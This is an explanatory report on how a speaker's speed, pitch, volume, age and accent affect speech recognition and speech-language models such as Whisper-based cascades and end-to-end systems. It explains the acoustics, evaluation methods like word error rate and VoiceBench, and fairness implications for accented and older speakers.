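# How a speaker's speed, age, pitch, volume and accent affect speech-language models, and what this means for fairness

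## How a speech-language model turns a voice into an answer

A speech-language model is an AI system that answers spoken input using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Many phone assistants, customer helplines and chatbot voice modes now work this way. The same question can get a better answer in one voice than in another. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for voice assistants, varies the speaker's speed, pitch, volume, age and accent. People can slow down or speak up, at least for a while, but they can't change their age and few can change their accent on demand, so a system that works badly for certain ages or accents serves whole groups of people badly.

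Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, traced one such failure. The question asked which of two films, *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel*, had the older director. Two computer-generated voices, one with a US accent and one with a Nigerian accent, read it aloud. Whisper, a speech recognition program from OpenAI, turned each recording into text. A search tool then fetched ten passages that looked relevant, and the language model GPT-4o mini used them to write an answer. Whisper transcribed the title as "Hanuman Patil Vijay" for the US voice, one letter off, and the system answered correctly. For the Nigerian-accented voice, it produced "Honourable Peter Vijay". Without a recognizable title, the search relied on the rest of the question, and the system named the wrong film.

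The language model worked the same way both times, but one of the texts it received was badly wrong, so the error arose before the language model began its work. Bao used a single synthetic voice per accent, so we can't estimate from this case how often Nigerian speakers have this problem.

### From the microphone to a picture of the sound

Speech travels as small, fast changes in air pressure. A microphone turns these into an electrical signal, and a computer measures that signal many times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, a speech recognition model that works with 16,000 measurements a second. Whisper is a useful example because many other systems use parts of it. For instance, five of the seven open end-to-end models that Chen and colleagues compared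 use its encoder.

A live assistant also has to decide when the speaker has finished. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a separate detector monitors the incoming audio for speech and ends the user's turn when the speech stops. If someone pauses for a long time mid-sentence, or their voice drops close to the level of the background noise, the detector could cut off part of their question before any recognition happens.

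Whisper then cuts the waveform into short windows. Each window lasts 25 milliseconds (400 measurements), and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds (160 measurements), so neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds. The windows are short because speech changes constantly, but the mouth barely moves in 25 milliseconds. They overlap because the software fades out the edges of each window, and without overlap the sound there would hardly count.

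For each window, a standard calculation called the Fourier transform works out how much energy the sound has at each frequency. The software then adds up this energy in 80 overlapping bands. The bands sit on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing: they are about 40 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and about 300 Hz apart near the top, because people tell low frequencies apart more finely than high ones. Finally it takes the logarithm. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024), a study that reused Whisper's encoder on stuttered speech, gives the same steps as formulas. Put together, in the form that Whisper's code uses, they amount to

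S(m, t) = log₁₀ [ Σ M(m, f) × |X(f, t)|² ], summed over all frequencies f,

where X(f, t) is the Fourier transform of window t at frequency f, and M(m, f) is the weight that band m gives to that frequency. The grid of S values is the log-mel spectrogram. Time runs along one side and frequency along the other, and each cell holds the energy at that moment in that band.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments and pads shorter recordings with silence, so its input is a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows, one row per frequency band. The documentation for Keras' *WhisperAudioConverter*, a separate implementation of this step, lists the same settings. Whisper large-v3, the later version that Bao used, has 128 bands and the same timing.

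### What the picture shows of a voice

When someone says a vowel, the vocal folds in their throat open and close at a regular rate, called the fundamental frequency and measured in hertz (cycles per second). Very roughly, it is 120 Hz for adult men, 210 Hz for adult women and 300 Hz for young children, with a lot of overlap. The folds also produce energy at whole multiples of this rate, called harmonics, so a 120 Hz voice also has energy at 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on.

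Pitch is how high or low a sound seems to a listener, and it differs from frequency in two ways. Listeners judge pitch steps by ratio, so the step from 100 to 200 Hz sounds about as big as the step from 200 to 400 Hz. People can also hear a pitch when the matching frequency is missing. Traditional phone lines cut out most sound below about 300 Hz, yet a man's voice still sounds low on the phone because listeners recover the pitch from the spacing of the remaining harmonics. Researchers usually measure pitch changes in semitones, and a rise of twelve semitones doubles the frequency. *VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a spoken test of general knowledge, shifted recordings by up to five semitones either way, which would move a 120 Hz voice to about 160 Hz or 90 Hz.

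The throat and mouth form a tube above the vocal folds that resonates at certain frequencies, called formants. Formants strengthen nearby harmonics, and speakers shift them by moving the tongue, jaw and lips. Vowels differ mainly in the frequencies of the lowest two formants. For an average American man, these are near 270 and 2,300 Hz in "heed" and near 730 and 1,100 Hz in the first vowel of "father".

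Formants also depend on the speaker's size. For a neutral vowel, the tube is closed at one end and open at the other, so its resonances are at (2n − 1)c / 4L, where n is 1, 2, 3, ..., c is the speed of sound (about 350 metres a second in the warm air of the throat) and L is the length of the tube. The first two resonances are at 500 and 1,500 Hz for an adult tract of 17.5 cm, and at about 730 and 2,190 Hz for a child's tract of 12 cm, so the same vowel appears in different rows of the spectrogram.

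Fundamental frequency and formants are independent in principle, which is why a singer can sing the same vowel on many notes. In a spectrogram, however, fundamental frequency affects how clearly the formants appear. A formant is visible only where there is a harmonic for it to strengthen, so a voice at 100 Hz, with a harmonic every 100 Hz, shows the formants in much finer detail than a voice at 300 Hz.

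Intensity is the power a sound carries, and decibels express it as a ratio. The difference between two sounds is 10 × log₁₀(I₁ / I₂) decibels, so ten times the intensity is 10 dB more and a hundred times is 20 dB more. Ordinary conversation at a metre is around 60 dB above the faintest sound people can typically hear. Loudness is how strong a sound seems. As a rule of thumb, a sound seems about twice as loud when it is 10 dB more intense. Loudness also depends on frequency, and a 100 Hz tone needs far more intensity than a 1,000 Hz tone to seem equally loud.

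The spectrogram records a sound's intensity and only roughly approximates how loud it seems to a listener. Turning a recording down by 20 dB divides every energy value by 100. Because the grid stores base-10 logarithms, this subtracts 2 from nearly every cell and leaves the pattern unchanged. According to Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, which documents Whisper's code, the software also raises any value more than 80 dB below the loudest point to that floor, then rescales the grid. So a quiet recording made in silence should lose very little. Quiet speech in a real room is harder to handle, because the background noise doesn't get quieter with the speaker.

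Speaking rate is the number of words or syllables per second. Conversational English runs at about two and a half words, or four to five syllables, a second. Syllables are the better unit because words vary so much in length. Each syllable gets about 20 columns of Whisper's spectrogram at five syllables a second, and about 10 at twice that speed.

### From picture to vectors

The speech encoder is a neural network that turns the spectrogram into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In Whisper, the spectrogram first passes through two small filtering layers. The second moves two columns at a time, which reduces 3,000 columns to 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. In the largest version, 32 more layers then refine the vectors, each 1,280 numbers long. These layers let every position use information from every other position in the 30 seconds, so the vector for a mumbled vowel can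 reflect the clear consonants around it.

Radford and colleagues trained the encoder and the part of Whisper that writes the text together, on 680,000 hours of internet audio. Training rewarded the right text and did not require the encoder to preserve information about the voice, but it still preserves a good deal. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) fitted simple regressions to predict the pitch and energy of the sound from Whisper's vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, energy scored 0.96 at the final layer and pitch 0.67, both only slightly lower than at the start.

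### Transcript or adapter

Systems then use these vectors in one of two ways. A cascaded system turns them into a transcript and gives the language model only that transcript. An end-to-end model gives the language model the vectors themselves.

In a cascaded system built on Whisper, a decoder writes the transcript a piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the encoder's vectors and the text so far. The transcript therefore reflects both the sound and the words that usually come next. Radford and colleagues found that early versions of Whisper wrote in plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many training transcripts contained speakers' names. Relying on likely words often helps. In the tests for *CARB* (2026), a dataset of spoken answers, giving recognition models the preceding context cut errors by 2 to 8%, with the biggest gains for one-word answers and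 for speakers with medium or heavy accents. But *CARB* also counts cases where a model writes down the expected answer although the speaker said something else.

A correct transcript keeps the speaker's wording but no trace of how fast, quiet or high the voice was. In the experiments of *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), language models were less accurate on questions worded as people casually say them, including hesitations. Tidying up the transcript while keeping its order recovered only a quarter to a half of the lost accuracy, and almost none on a set of maths problems.

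End-to-end models replace the transcript with an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words. With Whisper's largest encoder and a mid-sized Llama model, the adapter turns lists of 1,280 numbers into lists of 4,096. Cui and colleagues distinguish this design from a more fully end-to-end one, in which the model takes in speech as a sequence of sound codes and replies in sound codes, which another component turns into audio. According to *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice*, commercial systems mostly began as cascades and have been moving toward end-to-end designs because these respond faster and keep information that a transcript loses.

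These models may use surprisingly little of that extra information. Billa paired Whisper with the same language model that sits inside Ultravox, an end-to-end model, and gave both systems the same spoken questions. The two systems agreed almost perfectly when sorting news stories by topic, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. One commonsense question mentioned a "mountie", a Canadian police officer. Both systems mistook the word for "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto.

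This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since 81% of the shared mistakes on news topics happened with a correct transcript and so came from the shared language model. In the other experiment, Billa removed from the internal vectors of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, another end-to-end model, the information that predicts the words. Accuracy fell to essentially zero on every task, while removing a random portion of the same size did far less damage on most tasks. One task was a choice between positive and negative, where guessing would score 50%, so the removal must have stopped the models from giving usable answers. Still, the contrast with the random removal suggests that these models build something like a transcript internally and depend on it. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matched cascade noticeably less than Ultravox did, so end-to-end models differ in how closely they behave like cascades.

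Some information about the voice remains when the model starts its answer. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, had a synthetic voice read 353 tasks in a calm tone and in a mildly frustrated one. In two models whose internals they could inspect, a simple classifier using the encoder's vectors could tell the two tones apart 67% and 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. At the point where the model starts its answer, these figures were 61% and 54%. Seven of the eight models tested showed no detectable change in accuracy. The eighth scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice, although it labelled fewer than 2% of those clips as frustrated when asked. The frustrated readings also tended to be a little faster, so tone may not be the whole cause.

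A cascaded system can treat two speakers of the same words differently only if its transcripts differ, but an end-to-end model can do so even when it recognizes every word correctly. The evidence is mixed on which design works better with unfamiliar dialects.

### Where each property of the speaker comes in

When someone talks fast, each sound takes up fewer spectrogram columns, and then fewer encoder positions. Pitch sets the spacing of the harmonics, which affects how clearly the formants show. Volume raises or lowers the values across the whole spectrogram and determines how far the speech stands out from any background noise. Age affects several of these at once, because children have higher voices and shorter vocal tracts, and older people often speak more slowly. Accent changes which vowels and consonants a speaker produces for a given word, so the word can end up closer to a pattern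 that the encoder and decoder learned to link with a different word. This is probably how "Patal" became "Peter".

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate. A program lines the transcript up with the words actually spoken, using as few changes as possible, and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words spoken,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

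In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study from the British bank NatWest, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues recorded 90 people asking about their spending. When one speaker with a regional British accent asked "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", a speech recogniser transcribed it as "Hi Monte Santesco last year".

| Spoken | How | much | have | I | spent | at | Tesco | last | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
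| Transcript | Hi | Monte | – | – | – | – | Santesco | last | year |
| Error | S | S | D | D | D | D | S | | |

Three substitutions and four deletions make seven errors in nine words, an error rate of 78%. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

The result of this formula depends a lot on how people prepare the text. Another query in the NatWest study, "List purchases over £600 in the last 90 days", was transcribed as "This purchase is over six hundred pounds in the last ninety days". Compared as written, that's also seven errors in nine words. With the numbers written out in words on both sides, it's three errors in eleven, or 27%. Radford and colleagues found that this sort of standardising cut Whisper's error rate by up to half on some datasets. *REMORA* (2026), on a voice-operated memory assistant, reports an extreme case: a 77% error rate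 for mixed Hindi and English speech, mostly because the reference text was in Devanagari script and the recogniser wrote in Latin letters. Bao only put the text in lower case and split it at the spaces, so Bao's error rates don't compare directly with NatWest's.

A larger weakness of word error rate is that it counts every word the same. Across the recognisers that Haq and colleagues tested, word error rate was strongly correlated (−0.93) with how often the language model sent the correct request to the bank's software. But one recogniser got half the words wrong when other people were talking in the background and still led to the right request 67% of the time, since most of its errors were padding and it transcribed the words that mattered correctly. In *SD-QA* (Faisal, Keshava and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test of spoken questions from 255 speakers of 24 dialects, results for three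 dialects were slightly better with the imperfect transcripts than with the original written questions.

A transcript with a lower error rate can also lead to a worse outcome. The recognisers in the NatWest study regularly transcribed "sixty" as "sixteen" or "six". In a ten-word question that is an error rate of 10%, compared with 78% for the Tesco question. The assistant gave up on the garbled Tesco question, so the customer could see the failure and ask again, but the customer who asked about sixty days got a confident total for sixteen.

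## How researchers measure the effect of a voice

The bank customer who asked about sixty days got a useless answer even though the transcript was nearly perfect, so counting transcription errors isn't enough to measure how well a system serves a speaker. Researchers also check whether the answer is correct, or have people or another AI model rate the response. These measures often disagree, and a voice that seems to cause no problems on one measure can lead to worse results on another.

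### Transcripts, answers and ratings

To calculate word error rate, researchers need only a recording and the words actually spoken, but to measure correctness they need questions with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues use a program that finds the chosen letter in the model's reply. For factual questions, they average the results of two checks, one by an answer-matching program and one by GPT-4o mini, which is given the reference answer and outputs yes or no.

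Researchers use ratings for requests with no single right answer, such as asking for advice. GPT-4o mini gets the request and the reply as text and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means the reply is irrelevant or wrong, a 3 means it is mostly accurate but perhaps wordy, and a 5 means it is accurate and to the point, so the score mixes correctness with style. To check these scores, three people rated 150 replies, and on open requests GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated 0.92 with theirs. The sample had equal numbers of replies at each score level, though, and it's easier to agree with people on that spread than among the 4s and 5s that a good assistant mostly gets.

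In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues have users choose between the replies of 11 models during their own conversations, without knowing which model gave which reply. This shows which model users prefer, but it's less useful for comparing speakers because each user asks different things.

Word error rate does not always predict the quality of a model's answers. Chen and colleagues ran 199 questions through a cascade of Whisper and the language model Llama 3.1 8B under many kinds of distortion. Ratings generally fell as word error rate rose, but they still differed by about 1.5 points on the 5-point scale when the word error rate was near 50%. As in the NatWest tests, much depends on which words are wrong. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) also found that the recogniser with the lower word error rate did not always lead to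 fewer wrong answers.

A good language model can also repair some transcription mistakes. On VoiceBench's 100-point overall scale, the Whisper and Llama cascade loses 5.1 points when it gets instructions as speech instead of text, while Whisper with GPT-4o loses 2.5. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that transcription errors hurt language models by similar amounts, although some were much better at answering questions. In Korean, one wrong character can turn a question into a different one that also makes sense, and then nothing in the text shows the mistake.

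Word error rate can be hard to measure for end-to-end models. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) asked such models to transcribe spoken questions, and several answered them instead, which produced error rates of up to 134%. An end-to-end model can also recover meaning that a transcript would lose. In a noisy test in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade that used this transcript chose the wrong action. The end-to-end model could often recover the meaning in such cases, but it made other mistakes, such as replacing "rap" with "rock" in a request.

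Chen and colleagues argue that transcription tests are a poor guide to voice assistants, because a model can transcribe speech well and still answer badly. On LibriSpeech, a standard set of clean read speech, Qwen2-Audio has a word error rate of 1.6%, slightly better than Whisper's 1.8%. But on VoiceBench's spoken instructions, it scores 55.3 overall, against 76.8 for the Whisper and Llama cascade.

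Most of the gap between Qwen2-Audio and the cascade on spoken instructions is not caused by speech. Qwen2-Audio scores 18 points below the cascade on typed instructions and about 22 points below it on spoken ones. DiVA, another end-to-end model, is a better example of difficulty with speech. It uses the same Whisper encoder as the cascade and scores almost as well on typed instructions (79.1 against 81.8), but only 55.2 on spoken ones.

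Models with similar ratings can differ in how often they answer correctly. On spoken open requests, LLaMA-Omni is rated 3.70 and Qwen2-Audio 3.74. On spoken multiple-choice science questions, LLaMA-Omni gets 27% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen2-Audio gets 49%. The multiple-choice recordings are about three times as long as the open requests, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

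A correctness score can also depend on the form of the answer. Cui and colleagues transcribe each model's spoken reply and search it for the letter of the chosen answer. One model, SpeechGPT, scored almost 0%, far worse than guessing, so its replies must rarely have contained a letter that the program could match. A score that low can't show a difference between voices, because it can barely fall any further.

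### How VoiceBench works

Chen and colleagues released VoiceBench as a preprint in October 2024 with 5,783 spoken instructions. The journal version of April 2026 adds 1,000 reasoning questions, for a total of 6,783 in eight datasets.

| Dataset | Instructions | Voice | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | Synthetic | Open requests | Rating, 1–5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | Human | Open questions | Rating, 1–5 |
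| SD-QA | 553 | Human | Factual questions | % correct |
| OBQA | 455 | Synthetic | Multiple-choice science | % correct |
| MMSU | 3,074 | Synthetic | Multiple-choice, many subjects | % correct |
| BBH | 1,000 | Human | Reasoning | % correct |
| IFEval | 345 | Synthetic | Following format instructions | % followed |
| AdvBench | 520 | Synthetic | Harmful requests | % refused |

About a quarter of the instructions are human recordings. For the rest, GPT-4o rewrote numbers, symbols and abbreviations as words, and Google's text-to-speech service then produced the audio. Chen and colleagues left out requests that are hard to say aloud, such as those containing web addresses, and limited recordings to 30 seconds. They kept a factual question only if at least one of three strong language models could answer it from memory. The overall score is the average across the eight datasets, with ratings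 multiplied by 20.

The researchers tested seven open end-to-end models (Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2, VITA, Moshi and DiVA), two of OpenAI's audio models (GPT-4o-Audio and its smaller version), and the two cascades. They evaluated only the text of each reply, even if the model could also speak it.

The speaker tests mostly use 199 of the AlpacaEval requests. For speed, volume and pitch, Chen and colleagues changed the settings of Google's text-to-speech service. For age, they cloned voices with CosyVoice, a program that imitates a voice from a sample. The samples came from speakers aged 20 to 80, with one man and one woman per age group, and each group's score is the average of the two. The preprint also included child speech collected online. For accent, the researchers used human recordings of the SD-QA questions in 11 varieties of English and made synthetic versions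 of AlpacaEval requests in Australian, British, American and Indian accents.

Scores generally stay about the same over a range of each property, then fall past some threshold. Models that share a speech encoder, such as Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, had very similar score curves, which suggests that the encoder largely determines how well a model performs on unusual voices.

If this pattern is right, an average effect can be misleading, because most speakers might lose nothing while the few beyond the threshold get much worse answers. A straight line fitted through all of them would show a small loss for everyone.

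But the threshold may be partly due to the test. The 199 requests are fairly easy, and the Whisper and Llama cascade scores close to the top of the scale on them. A model can get a word wrong in a simple request and still give an answer that scores 4 or 5. On questions where every word matters, scores might start falling much earlier.

### Newer models

Open end-to-end models have improved a lot on VoiceBench's general tasks since 2024, and the best now scores slightly higher than Whisper with GPT-4o. Those scores don't include the speaker tests. No one seems to have repeated the full speaker tests on the leading models of 2026 yet, but there are partial repeats.

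*VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese test that uses only human recordings. It covers nine models, including GPT-4o-Audio and the newer Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat. Its speaker tests have 95 items for age, 108 for accent, 100 for volume and 46 for speed, but none for pitch. Where possible, the same person recorded the same text twice, once normally and once with the change being tested. For volume and speed, the researchers edited existing recordings. The age test has to compare different people, because one person can't re-record a sentence at a different age.

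Qwen3-Omni's and Fun-Audio-Chat's scores fell relatively little. GLM-4-Voice's score fell from over 80 out of 100 to below 40 in the hardest conditions, which included fast speech and older voices. The speed test covers only fast speech, so it can't show whether scores also drop when speech is slower than some threshold.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the best recent models have less trouble with speech in general. When *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) replaced the audio with a transcript, the strongest models performed about the same and the weakest improved. VoiceBench's results for the 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to how large the effects are today, especially in the strongest systems.

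### Synthetic and human speech

Synthetic speech makes controlled tests easy to run. To see what it misses, Chen and colleagues compared synthetic versions of the CommonEval questions with the originals, which volunteers had recorded on their own devices.

| Model | Human recordings | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Llama cascade | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| DiVA | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.46 | 3.67 |
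| Qwen2-Audio | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| VITA | 2.15 | 3.21 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.02 | 2.23 |

Every model scored higher with synthetic speech. VITA gained more than a point, perhaps because its encoder had much less training than Whisper's and performs poorly with ordinary microphones and background noise.

The six models ranked almost the same in both tests. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the number of pairs of models in the same order in both tests, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, and only DiVA and LLaMA-Omni swap places, so tau is (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87.

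We can therefore learn little about the size of the errors from a high tau. VITA's jump from 2.15 to 3.21 doesn't affect the ranking because VITA is second from last on both tests. Scores on synthetic speech also only weakly predict which questions a model answers badly in human speech. The rank correlation between a model's scores on the human and synthetic versions ranged from 0.39 for VITA to 0.71 for the cascade, where 1 is perfect agreement.

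Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, used Turkish speech recognition to investigate what synthetic speech is missing. They made synthetic copies of 507 human recordings, bringing them closer to the originals step by step. They started with a stock voice, then used a stock voice with similar pitch, then a clone of the actual speaker. Next they matched the background noise and sound quality of the original recording, and finally the speaker's speed.

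They measured each synthetic set by the number of randomly chosen human recordings that would estimate a recogniser's true error rate equally well. All 507 sentences in a stock voice matched only about 9 human recordings. The best combination, a clone plus the original sound quality, matched 122, with an uncertainty range of 49 to 239. With a larger panel of recognisers, the estimate for that combination was 70.

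When the synthetic speech was too easy, adding the noise and sound quality of the original recordings brought the error level closer to that of real speech, but didn't help identify the hard sentences. Cloning the speaker did help identify them. With one cloning program, agreement about which sentences were hard rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Matching pitch alone helped with neither problem.

A clone can resemble the speaker and still be too easy to understand. In these results, the program whose clones were closest to the original speakers produced speech with an error rate 10 points lower than that of the real recordings. If cloning makes an older person's speech clearer in the same way, a test that uses clones would understate the effect of age. Matching the speaker's speed raised the error rate from 5.2 to 13.5 points above that of the real recordings. Tuncer and colleagues couldn't tell whether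 this came from the timing or from the program changing the speed badly, and any test that sets speed by text-to-speech could have the same problem.

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) test seven speech recognition systems using only human recordings. They argue that synthetic speech lacks the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real speech and makes failures look rarer than they are. Consistent with this, accents lowered performance more in VoiceBench's human recordings than in its synthetic ones.

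### The same words in different voices

In a same-words test, researchers present identical words in different voices and compare the results. Any difference should then come from the voice alone. The question about *Hanuman Patal Vijay* in two synthetic accents was one such test. Cui and colleagues ran a much larger one, with 13,938 exam questions in six synthetic voices from OpenAI.

The six voices made little difference overall. GLM-4-Voice answered between 36.4% and 38.2% of questions correctly, depending on the voice. But in individual subjects, many gaps between voices exceeded 10 points. Chance could explain a good part of these gaps. With about 250 questions per subject on average, a score near 38% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap between the best and worst of six voices could reach 8 points even if the voices had no effect.

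A same-words test needs a baseline for how much results vary when nothing relevant changes. When Tuncer and colleagues generated the same cloned speech twice with different random settings, agreement between the two versions on which sentences were hard was only 0.69. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) checked how consistently models answered when the accent, the speaker's gender or the order of the answer options changed. Agreement across accents and genders was about 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reordering the options, which should make no difference, changed the answers more.

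The methods used to produce the voices also cause problems. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested four newer open models at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal speed, but its method also changes pitch, so a lower score could come from either change. If the method simply plays the recording faster, a factor of 1.2 raises the pitch by 12 × log₂(1.2), or about 3.2 semitones. Cloned voices may also not sound like the original speaker. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners compared pairs of recordings. They judged a speaker and that speaker's clone to be different people in 41% of responses, compared with 29% for all same-speaker pairs, including those with clones.

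Quality checks can remove the voices a study needs to test. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) kept a cloned clip only if Whisper transcribed it with a word error rate below 10% and a program scored it as similar enough to the original speaker. This filter was sensible for building training data about who said what. In a test of how voices affect models, it would remove the voices that Whisper has trouble with, and the remaining ones would show little effect.

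Even a perfect same-words test covers only part of a group's experience, because speakers of a dialect often use different words and grammar, and the test removes that difference by design.

### Confounds in recorded speech

Recordings of different people speaking in their own words avoid artificial voices, but the groups may then differ in more than the property under study, a problem called a confound. For the English part of their test, Tay and colleagues took children's speech from two collections and the speech of older adults and accented speakers from versions of a third. The children therefore said different things from the adults, and probably into different microphones. Average clip length also varies from about 2 to 6 seconds across the child, older and accented sets in the two languages covered. This matters because, according to Tay and colleagues, recognisers often fail on very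 short utterances.

To limit this, they removed noisy clips of children and, for older adults, hand-picked recordings in which the effects of age on the voice stood out and dialect played little part. This selection makes age a more likely explanation for the errors, but it also favours people whose voices sound old. Their English "older adults" start at 50, and many people of that age sound much like younger speakers, so the result may overstate the problem for a typical member of the group.

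The number of speakers is easy to overlook. If each of S speakers reads Q questions, the uncertainty in the group's average score is roughly

variance = σ²ₛ / S + σ²ₑ / (S × Q),

where σₛ is how much speakers in the group differ from one another and σₑ is the remaining variation between questions. More questions shrink only the second term. VoiceBench has 199 questions per voice but only two voices per age group, so the first term hardly shrinks.

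A side experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much results vary between individual voices. Five synthetic voices from three speech programs read the same 199 requests. VITA's ratings ranged from 3.14 to 3.79, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for the Whisper and Llama cascade. If people of the same age differ as much as these voices do, VITA's ratings for two age groups of two speakers each would typically differ by about 0.3 points just because of which speakers were chosen. With eleven speakers per group, about the average per dialect in the full SD-QA collection, that difference would fall to a little over 0.1.

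## Speaking speed

Speaking rate is the number of syllables a person says per second, including pauses. Articulation rate leaves the pauses out. Someone who says 40 syllables in ten seconds, with two seconds of silence, has a speaking rate of 4 and an articulation rate of 5. People can speak slowly by stretching their sounds or by pausing more often, and a voice assistant can handle one well and the other badly.

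### What counts as fast speech

When people speak quickly, they shorten vowels more than consonants, and unstressed syllables more than stressed ones. They also merge or drop neighbouring sounds, so "did you eat yet" can come out as something like "jeet yet".

Software speeds up a recording in simpler ways. Time compression, which podcast apps use, removes tiny slices of sound throughout the recording and keeps the pitch the same. Simply playing the recording faster raises every frequency by the same factor. At 1.5 times normal speed (1.5x), a 120 Hz voice becomes a 180 Hz voice and a formant at 500 Hz moves to 750 Hz, so the speaker sounds like a smaller person.

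Researchers use "speed" for several different changes to speech. Cui and colleagues changed the tempo of their questions at constant pitch. *PolySpeech-100* used faster and slower playback, which also changed the pitch of its voices. Chen and colleagues used the speed setting of a text-to-speech program, which gives shorter sounds at about the same pitch. None of these studies used recordings of people hurrying, so their results are much better evidence of how models cope with short sounds than of how they cope with slurred ones.

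### How people understand fast and slow speech

People understand time-compressed speech surprisingly well. In a 1969 review of experiments, the psychologists Emerson Foulke and Thomas Sticht concluded that comprehension falls only slightly up to about 275 words a minute, nearly twice the speed of ordinary conversation, and then falls much faster.

People seem to struggle with fast speech partly because they need time to process it. Ghitza and Greenberg (2009), in *On the Possible Role of Brain Rhythms in Speech Perception*, compressed sentences to a third of their length, and listeners got more than half the words wrong. The researchers then cut the compressed audio into 40-millisecond pieces and put 80 milliseconds of silence after each one. This restored the original length without adding any speech, and listeners made far fewer errors. Whisper's encoder receives the whole recording at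 once, so extra time wouldn't help it in the same way. It more likely struggles with fast speech because each sound covers so little of the spectrogram.

In *Word Perception in Fast Speech*, Janse (2004) found that Dutch listeners processed words more slowly in natural fast speech than in recordings artificially compressed to the same rate. Giving compressed speech the uneven timing of a fast talker also slowed them down. If models react similarly, tests with compressed speech overstate how well they understand fast talkers.

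Listeners also judge how long a sound is by comparing it with the speech around it. The vowel in "peel" is usually longer than the one in "pill", but a hurried "peel" can be shorter than a relaxed "pill". Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*. They put a word halfway between "pill" and "peel" after the phrase "I heard them say", and randomly sped up or slowed down each tenth of a second. Slow speech from about 800 to 300 milliseconds before the word made listeners hear "pill", because the vowel seemed short by comparison. Slow speech just before the word made them hear "peel". Native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese all showed this pattern.

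People often slow down all of their speech when talking to someone who is less fluent. Tuttösí and colleagues played English sentences in a synthetic voice to 56 French speakers and asked them to pick the word they heard. The voice started out fairly fast. In sentences with one test word, listeners got 60.2% of the long-vowel words (such as "peel") and 16.9% of the short-vowel words (such as "pill") wrong.

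| What the voice slowed | Errors on long vowels | Errors on short vowels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2% | 16.9% |
| The whole sentence | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Only long-vowel words and the sounds around them | 29.5% | 16.9% |

Slowing the whole sentence made "pill" sound more like "peel". Averaged over words with short and long vowels, it still reduced errors from about 38% to 34%, but targeted slowing reduced them to about 23%. The listeners didn't notice this advantage, and rated the voice as clearer when it also stretched the short vowels, although this made them mishear more words with those vowels.

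Whisper reacted differently to the same voice. Its errors on the test words fell from 21.4% to 16.4% when the whole sentence was slower, while targeted slowing barely helped. After the slowing, most of its remaining mistakes were unrelated words, such as "peak" for "peel", so it doesn't seem to rely on vowel length as the French listeners did. Because the voice started about a third faster than its default speed, the experiment mainly shows that Whisper does better when a fast voice slows down, not that people should speak slowly to it.

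People who are trying to be understood do more than slow down. Phoneticians call this style clear speech, and people produce it when asked to speak as if to someone who is hard of hearing. Krause and Braida (2004), in *Acoustic Properties of Naturally Produced Clear Speech at Normal Speaking Rates*, studied talkers who had learned to speak clearly without slowing down. Their speech had more energy between 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, a range that carries much of the information about vowels and consonants, and its intensity rose and fell more strongly over each sentence. Stretching a recording adds neither of these, so a test on slowed audio leaves out some of the benefit of a real person's slow, careful speech.

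### What speed does to a model's input

A vowel that lasts 80 milliseconds covers four of the 20-millisecond positions in Whisper's encoder. At double speed it covers two positions, and at half speed it covers eight. Consonants can be shorter. The burst of a "t" may last only 20 milliseconds, or one position. At double speed it lasts 10 milliseconds, so a single spectrogram window contains more of the neighbouring sounds than of the burst.

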